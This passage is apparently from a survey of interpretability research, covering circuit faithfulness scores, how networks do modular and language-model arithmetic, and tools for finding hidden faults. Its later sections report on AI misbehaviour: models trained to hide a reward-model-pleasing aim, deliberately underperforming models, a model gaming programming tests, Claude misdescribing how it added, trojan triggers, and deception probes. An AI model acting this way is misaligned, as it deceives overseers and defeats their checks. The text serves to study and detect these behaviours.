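Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of SP that selects edges, 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks used language models with published circuits, and ten came from InterpBench. They compared only circuits of the same size that the same method had found. On the four language-model tasks, with resampling for both F and Q, they found:

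| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so on the indirect-object task one point is three answers out of 300. They set no minimum gap for these pairs, and any two scores will often disagree about circuits that are almost tied. Asiaee, who put confidence intervals on this kind of score, found that some apparent differences between methods on the indirect-object task have no statistical support. For a score between 0 and 1 averaged over n independent tests, a conservative 95% margin is

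ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

or about 14 points for n = 100. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts reduces the noise considerably, but probably not enough to make a single gap of one point reliable.

F and Q can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, which is the wrong answer but a KL divergence of only 0.0008. Circuit B gives them 80% and 20%, which is the right answer but a divergence of 0.21. Q favours B, but A arguably better reflects the model's near-even split.

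A separate experiment by Geng and colleagues produced results that are harder to dismiss. They made rival circuits by exchanging some edges of a reference circuit for others. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of pairs of these rivals when they calculated it with resampling. When they used zeros, F misranked 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points, although the circuits and their Q were the same. On one InterpBench task, they compared the rivals with the planted circuit. With zeros, F was higher for the circuit with the lower Q in 71.7% of these comparisons, and the average loss was 61 points. Someone who used this score without knowing which circuit was planted would usually have rejected the true one, though InterpBench networks are a hard case for zeros because Gupta and colleagues had trained them only with swaps.

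### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues explain the misranking by what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still read signals from outside it, and the test replaces those signals. Suppose a component multiplies its own signal by a background signal that is normally 1. If the replacement from another prompt is 0.2, the component's output falls to a fifth, even though it belongs in the circuit. A rival circuit that ignores the background would be unaffected and could score higher, despite being a worse match for the model.

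To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the loss in Q was at least half a point and F made the same mistake on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the error on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections, typically a single group, was enough.

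The replaced signals therefore influence which circuit ranks higher. It is less clear how often they cause the errors, because the researchers tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, and a similar search might also overturn many correct rankings. They also selected the pairs for being stable errors, so the 96% doesn't apply to misranked pairs in general.

A successful repair may also mean that the circuit was incomplete. If a circuit works only when a particular signal arrives from outside, the source of that signal may belong in the circuit, in which case the low score was correct. Geng and colleagues say that restored signals may supply information the circuit would not compute on its own, and they don't offer restoration as a new score.

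Like F, Q replaces everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. If this resampling distorts F, it can also distort Q, and the circuit labelled "better" may only be better at coping with resampling. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. Their results on language models show that two reasonable scores disagree, but don't establish which circuit the model uses. Q does at least agree with the planted answers in InterpBench, where the reference circuits scored between 97% and 100%.

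A single faithfulness score is therefore a poor replacement for human agreement. It removes the influence of the grader's expectations, but it depends on how the researcher replaces the missing signals, and no one knows the right way to do that. Competition could make this worse. In the MIB-based contest described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in the circuit track competed on the area under the faithfulness curve, which gave an advantage to any circuit that worked unusually well with the replacements.

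*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) responds to the problem by reporting six checks instead of one score. More checks help only if they don't all fail together. Geng and colleagues also calculated two other common faithfulness scores from the same runs, based on how strongly the circuit prefers right answers to wrong ones. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits found in the language models, all three scores ranked the circuit with the lower Q above the other. Even a simple planted circuit can reveal an error that the scores share, because it comes from outside those runs.

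## Mechanisms that people did not expect, and how they were found

To find out whether training produces mechanisms that no person would design, researchers have to study networks that learned a task through training, not networks with planted circuits. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and one way to work this out is with angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

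### Adding with sines and cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a version of this in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

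The first clue to the mechanism was that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, showed that the network places each number a on several circles at once:

cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), with wₖ = 2πk/113

On circle k, moving from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn. Only five circles mattered, those with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network combines the two inputs in the way described by a school identity,

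cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb),

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where αₖ is the weight of circle k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct. A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On circle 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away, so its cosine is 0.998. Over all five circles, with equal weights, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 out of 5.

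This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and the error fell when the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Using this explanation, the researchers also found that the circles had been forming gradually during training, long before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped.

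A method that rewards readable features would probably have missed all this. A cosine at frequency 42 is highest for the inputs 0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78 and 105, and someone asked what those numbers have in common might well call the neuron noise. The pattern becomes clear only after multiplying each number by 42, since every product is within 3 of a multiple of 113.

### A second algorithm for the same task

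Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks on addition with 59 numbers and found that some of them use a different procedure from the clock. These networks also put the numbers on circles. But the clock procedure requires multiplication, which is hard for a network whose attention is fixed, so such a network averages the two points instead. It had been tempting to assume that every network trained on this task uses the clock, because the clock is surprising but easy to understand.

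On a clock face, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 8 and 6, which also add up to 2, lies in the same direction, while the midpoints of 12 and 2 and of 11 and 3 lie towards 1. All these midpoints are on the line from 1 through the centre to 7, so a midpoint on this line means that the answer is 2. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the face into slices like a pizza. The method is weak at the centre, where all the lines cross. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and could belong to any answer.

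With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different nearly opposite pairs. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues noticed the second procedure because predictions of the clock account failed. The scores depended on the difference between the two inputs, and they responded in almost the same way to small changes in either input. The clock formula implies neither. The two formulas for a single circle are

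clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good but incomplete explanation, since published circuits often leave as much unexplained.

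More recent work casts doubt on the clock itself. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the very networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples of each procedure. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time. Each neuron's input has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ = ψ for every neuron, this equals (cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ. The whole group then depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza procedure. The "clock" network also had this structure, as did nearly all the networks of both types that they trained. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Their criticism does not affect the circles or the cosine-shaped scores. They reject only the step in between, where attention was thought to multiply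 the sines and cosines. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match to the same formula for neuron inputs in another small model.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both procedures as versions of one strategy, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network picks the number that is in every set. This strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

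Specialists' expectations can also fail. A theory called neural collapse predicts that a trained classifier will spread its P classes over P − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition repeatedly arrange their classes in a two-dimensional ring instead.

### Three accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single explanation for how networks learn any finite group. Mathematicians can represent each element g as a matrix ρ(g), in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. On this account the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer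 c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For the right answer the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier formula turns out to be a special case.

The theory was elegant, and the evidence for it looked strong. For a network trained on five-card shuffles, two of the score patterns that the theory predicts explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only those two patterns cut the error on unseen pairs by 70%.

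*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. Instead, most neurons responded in the same way to all the shuffles within a family, called a coset. One such neuron helps determine whether two shuffles in a row move card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle puts card 1 in one of five places, which contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input. The second moves a card to place 5 from one of those places, which contributes the same number with the opposite sign. If the places match, the contributions cancel, so if the neuron fires, card 1 is not in place 5. The network works out the answer from many such exclusions.

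The coset account made the strange prediction that the network should do better if neurons of this type counted negative inputs as positive. These neurons normally ignore negative inputs, but the computation depends only on whether the input is zero. When the researchers made the change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits cosets equally well. They write that the circuits they found surprised them.

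Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They used an explanation to build an idealised network, calculated the margin by which the right answer wins in it, and put an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. For any pair where the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

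Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either earlier account. The matrix account left the multiplication step as a black box. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for all 100 networks they tested, because it doesn't specify the neurons' values precisely enough. Still, every network had the properties that both accounts reported. Wu and colleagues combined the accounts into a more specific structure, in which the matrices only permute a small set of vectors. This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time that checking every pair took. It also explained why networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first family and 100 for the second. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts.

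A failed proof does not refute an explanation, because the method used to turn the explanation into a proof may give too weak a guarantee. The new account also gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, and in many of those the researchers could see that the structure differed from their description. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing those interventions therefore only weakly supports the coset account.

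Elegance was even weaker evidence. Group theory supplies elegant formulas for this task whether or not a network uses them, so researchers could have found an elegant account even if it was wrong. This means that s and q in the likelihood ratio are close. Elegance helped both teams decide what to look for, and they found real properties that way, but they could not use it to tell which parts of the computation they had left out.

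### How language models add

Using the method from the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, say between 88 and 97. The other works out that the last digit is 5, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Any ten consecutive numbers include each last digit exactly once, so only 95 fits both results. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

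Anthropic had asked whether Claude takes the steps it writes down, and in this case it did not. A grader who judged explanations by their agreement with human intuition would have given the model's description full marks and might have rejected the two-path explanation.

Researchers still disagree about how other language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because many of them raise it. The model kept most of its performance with about 200 neurons per layer. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics,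 but they had chosen the categories by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to count.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is a single algorithm after all. In the three models they studied, a number a lies on a kind of helix:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

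The first term of the helix increases steadily with the number a, and the other terms go around circles with different periods T. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 tracks whether the number is even. The test was activation patching on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Inserting the helix for the right first number into a run with the wrong first number raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original activation and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the helix does not capture everything the models represent about numbers.

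Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, yet one denies that there is a single algorithm and the other names one. They may disagree partly because they describe the models at different levels. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be picking out the peak of a slow wave, and one that responds to a particular last digit could be following a wave that repeats every ten numbers. *Close enough?* (2026), summarizing earlier work, describes models that use slow waves for the approximate size of an answer and fast ones for remainders, much like the two paths in Claude. It also cites evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to what children learn at school.

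*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months by a more familiar method than results from small networks would lead one to expect. Small networks can do such sums in a single step on a circle, but Llama first does ordinary addition in base ten and then converts the result. To find the month five months after September, the ninth month, it would add 5 to 9 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, or February, as many people would.

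*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the mechanism can also depend on how text is divided into tokens. In models trained only on addition, circles appeared reliably when numbers were split over several tokens, because each part of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. When each number was one token, circles appeared with some optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights during training) but not others.

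### Features that people cannot see

People can follow all of these ways of adding once they are explained, but image classifiers also use features that are much harder to describe. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes often add real evidence for "cat" that people can't see.

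For a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it points to the right class on average:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if a small, well-chosen change δ to each image can make it point the wrong way on average:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] < 0

To test whether a classifier can learn from such features alone, they took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each photograph slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to a different class that they had chosen, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as obvious dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on this set and tested that classifier on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

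When they had chosen the new classes at random, the classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they always changed the label to the next class on the list, so everything a person can see in the training images would teach a classifier to give the wrong answer. The classifier still got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right.

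The experiment shows that these features are enough to classify real images, but it doesn't measure how much a normally trained classifier relies on them. To the extent that it does, a faithful heatmap will highlight things that mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist and affect the output without having to name any of them. Pierucci and colleagues recommend the same order in the search for xeno-representations, with naming left until after a feature's existence and effect have been shown.

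### Concepts from a chess program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so it may know things about chess that people don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describe how they found the concepts for the puzzles that Been Kim's team gave to grandmasters. They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. For each concept, they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

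v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line and z⁻ one from the rejected line. They also kept v sparse, so that it used few of the network's internal values.

Nobody had to recognise a concept at this stage. The researchers then discarded directions that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's games could, which favoured unfamiliar concepts. To test whether each concept could be taught, they gave example positions to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if that version learned to choose the right moves in new positions. The four grandmasters later learned from examples too, without a definition in words.

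Their improvement suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero discovered. With only four players, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. It also can't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already removed the concepts that the weaker program failed to learn.

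### Not expected and not understandable

An unexpected mechanism can still be easy to understand. Someone designing an adder would be unlikely to think of averaging points on a circle, but a clock face is enough to explain it. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the wave-like features in language models, "although initially surprising, are sensible", because last digits repeat every ten numbers. People relying on intuition would have rejected many of the findings described here before anyone had studied the mechanisms, but afterwards they would have accepted most of them, along with some incomplete or wrong explanations.

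The researchers succeeded because their tools did not require each part to make sense by itself. Nanda and colleagues looked for frequencies, and Stander and colleagues checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of the five-card shuffles. These tools also have built-in assumptions, since a Fourier transform is good at finding waves and a search through subgroups can find only cosets. But when an assumption is wrong, the fit is usually poor, and a poor fit led Zhong and colleagues to the pizza procedure.

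Published cases probably make unexpected mechanisms look more understandable than they are, because researchers seldom publish mechanisms they can't explain. Zhong and colleagues are unusually open about what they left out. Only 34% of their one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. They left the rest for future study, including some that arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve. Their standard for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used a less tidy version of the same procedure. For the others, nobody knows whether the mechanism is hard to understand or just hasn't been studied enough.

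## Finding hidden faults that nobody has described

Researchers who studied addition in small networks knew what the networks were doing and only had to find out how. Someone checking a model before release may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A tool that does well on familiar cases helps them only if it also leads them to a fault nobody has told them about.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

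Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with planted shortcuts. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes, and measured

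spurious score = share of these images that the classifier now moves to the class with the shortcut

They counted a classifier as faulty if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, heatmaps from the faulty classifiers highlighted it. The heatmaps did much worse with the blurred background. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. This limitation matters less if the shortcut is common. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL collection had a source tag, so ten random ones would have an 89% chance of including at least one tag. If only one picture in 1,000 had a tag, the chance would be 1%.

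The heatmaps also raised false alarms. For tagged photographs of dogs, the researchers measured how similar each heatmap was to one that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Classifier that relies on the tag | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

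In plain gradient maps, the normal classifier looked slightly more dependent on the tag than the faulty one. On hand X-rays, the faulty classifier correctly looked more dependent, by 0.09 to 0.21.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other group to find out. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

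| Explanation | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people who did not know about the shortcuts more doubtful, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier. TCAV's success also depends on prior knowledge in a stronger sense, because it can test only concepts that someone thought to supply.

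*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. A measurable difference between the explanations of a faulty model and those of a normal one is encouraging, but an engineer usually has only one model and doesn't know whether it is faulty.

### Building an image that triggers the fault

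Feature synthesis adjusts a picture until the classifier gives a chosen answer, so it doesn't need an image that already contains the problem. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested it on 12 trojans, which are planted faults that make a specific trigger produce a wrong answer. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made their classifier label it "bullfrog", and a fork made it label the photograph "cicada". Other triggers were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur.

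They first gave 16 attribution methods images with an emoji or similar patch already in them. Most struggled to beat an edge detector at locating the patch. They then tested nine feature synthesis methods by showing the resulting pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Pictures designed to excite neurons inside the network helped less than pictures designed to excite the output for the wrong answer.

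Multiple choice makes the task easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies a list that includes the fault. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong. The survey also favours methods that produce recognisable pictures, because the researchers chose triggers that the public would recognise, and a participant could identify a fork only if the picture looked like one. A method that fooled the classifier with an abstract texture might have found a real fault and still scored no better than guessing.

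### Audits of language models

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues organised an audit of a language model they had trained to please reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The auditors' techniques included SAEs, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful teams found the objective by inspecting active features. The audit project also introduced a way to get information from a model without looking inside it, by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Models may reveal things there that training has taught them to hide when they answer.

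Since the auditors had several techniques, we can't tell from three successes out of four how much SAEs added. Human audits are also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again. Results vary with the task, too. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. They classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after they were allowed to train the models.

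Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them compare tools one at a time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with chat transcripts that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

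| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used another language model to generate many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did not help.

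Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit overall on any type of model. In one case, though, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts with SAEs, after the features led it to look at AI policy, compared with one of 16 without them. However, the researchers had also used this model while developing the tools, and the agent found the bias in 15 attempts with either of two tools that only supply prompts.

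The agent sometimes had the right evidence but didn't use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. SAE features about the input and output formats of competitive programming were active, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. People might have done better with the same features. A poor AuditBench score therefore reflects both the tool and the agent using it.

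### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Even the modest gains from interpretability tools may depend on how researchers train the behaviour into a model. Szablewski and colleagues trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

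On average, the oracles' answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal later training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The strongest results generally required comparison with a copy of the model that lacked the quirk, which a real auditor may not have. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also finds that audit results correlate with measures of how realistic a planted behaviour is, but warns that optimising for those measures could make them misleading.

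In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour that models showed on real user prompts, instead of planting it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short program. A function called with the values 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the program called the two values "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Changing the prompt in this way shows what caused a behaviour that nobody planted.

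They then gave other language models the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. Some of these models could also use SAEs, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour.

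Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is relatively easy to detect. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, that word may stand out in its activations during an unrelated conversation. But the cause of a natural mistake is usually something already in the prompt, such as the name "max". The tools' output generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them.

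However, the comparison changes the task as well as the type of behaviour, from planted to natural. In an audit, the investigator has to think of a hypothesis, whereas here the model only had to judge one it was given. Google DeepMind's team had found SAEs most useful for suggesting explanations, which this experiment doesn't test. It does suggest that success on planted behaviour is a poor guide to whether a tool can identify the cause of natural behaviour.

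### Why deception is harder to test

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a hospital tag by pasting one onto an X-ray and seeing whether the answer changes. Labeling an answer as deceptive also requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently classify this way.

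Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because whining has worked before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be similar. Experiments can help to distinguish a reflex from deliberate deception, for instance by checking whether the behaviour changes when the listener is plainly sceptical, but most datasets of deceptive answers don't include such experiments.

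Role-play causes a different problem. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. An author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to deceive the reader, so a detector that didn't flag this response might be right.

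A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often label an answer as a lie if the model answers differently under another prompt. For example, the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and otherwise answers correctly. This assumes that the model believes the same thing under both prompts. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get the model to admit otherwise. They suspect that it had accepted the claim, in which case its false answer was sincere.

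Planting the deception doesn't solve these problems, because training changes what a model says but not necessarily what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One translated a user's sentence into French with feminine word endings because it believed the user was a woman, then denied knowing the user's gender.

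This is much better evidence of a lie, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circular problem. To prove that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers must be able to detect the belief, so they can build test cases only from lies that are already detectable somewhere. The deception people fear most may leave no such evidence.

### What a deception probe learns

The usual detector is a linear probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to train one. Researchers make the model produce a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a deceptive one. They average the activations over the answer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just check whether the statement is true. The probe then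 learns to classify these averages as honest or deceptive. Because the model produces the same words both times, the label "deceptive" records only which instruction the researchers gave.

Using such a probe on other kinds of deception assumes that they all shift activations in a similar direction. Smith and colleagues explain how this assumption could be wrong. A chess program that runs a separate search for each move may often attack with one piece by moving another out of the way, although nothing inside it represents that tactic. A model might likewise deceive people regularly without an internal feature for deception.

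Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The standard wording had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten test sets, where 0.5 is guessing. On a set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. The best single alternative wording reached 0.721. They also wrote prompts based on a list of human deceptions, such as bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and chose the best one for each test set, which gave an average of 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they chose the wording after seeing the results.

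Probes trained on examples from the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two labels, but the researchers needed labelled examples of the right kind to find it, and nobody has such examples for a kind of deception that isn't on the list.

There is some evidence for a more general signal. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models detected lies in others, and a probe trained on English lies worked perfectly in four other languages. But the researchers had asked for those lies. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's word probabilities on both prompted lies and their 13 trained models. The median balanced accuracy of these detectors fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is guessing. A language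 model that read the trained models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

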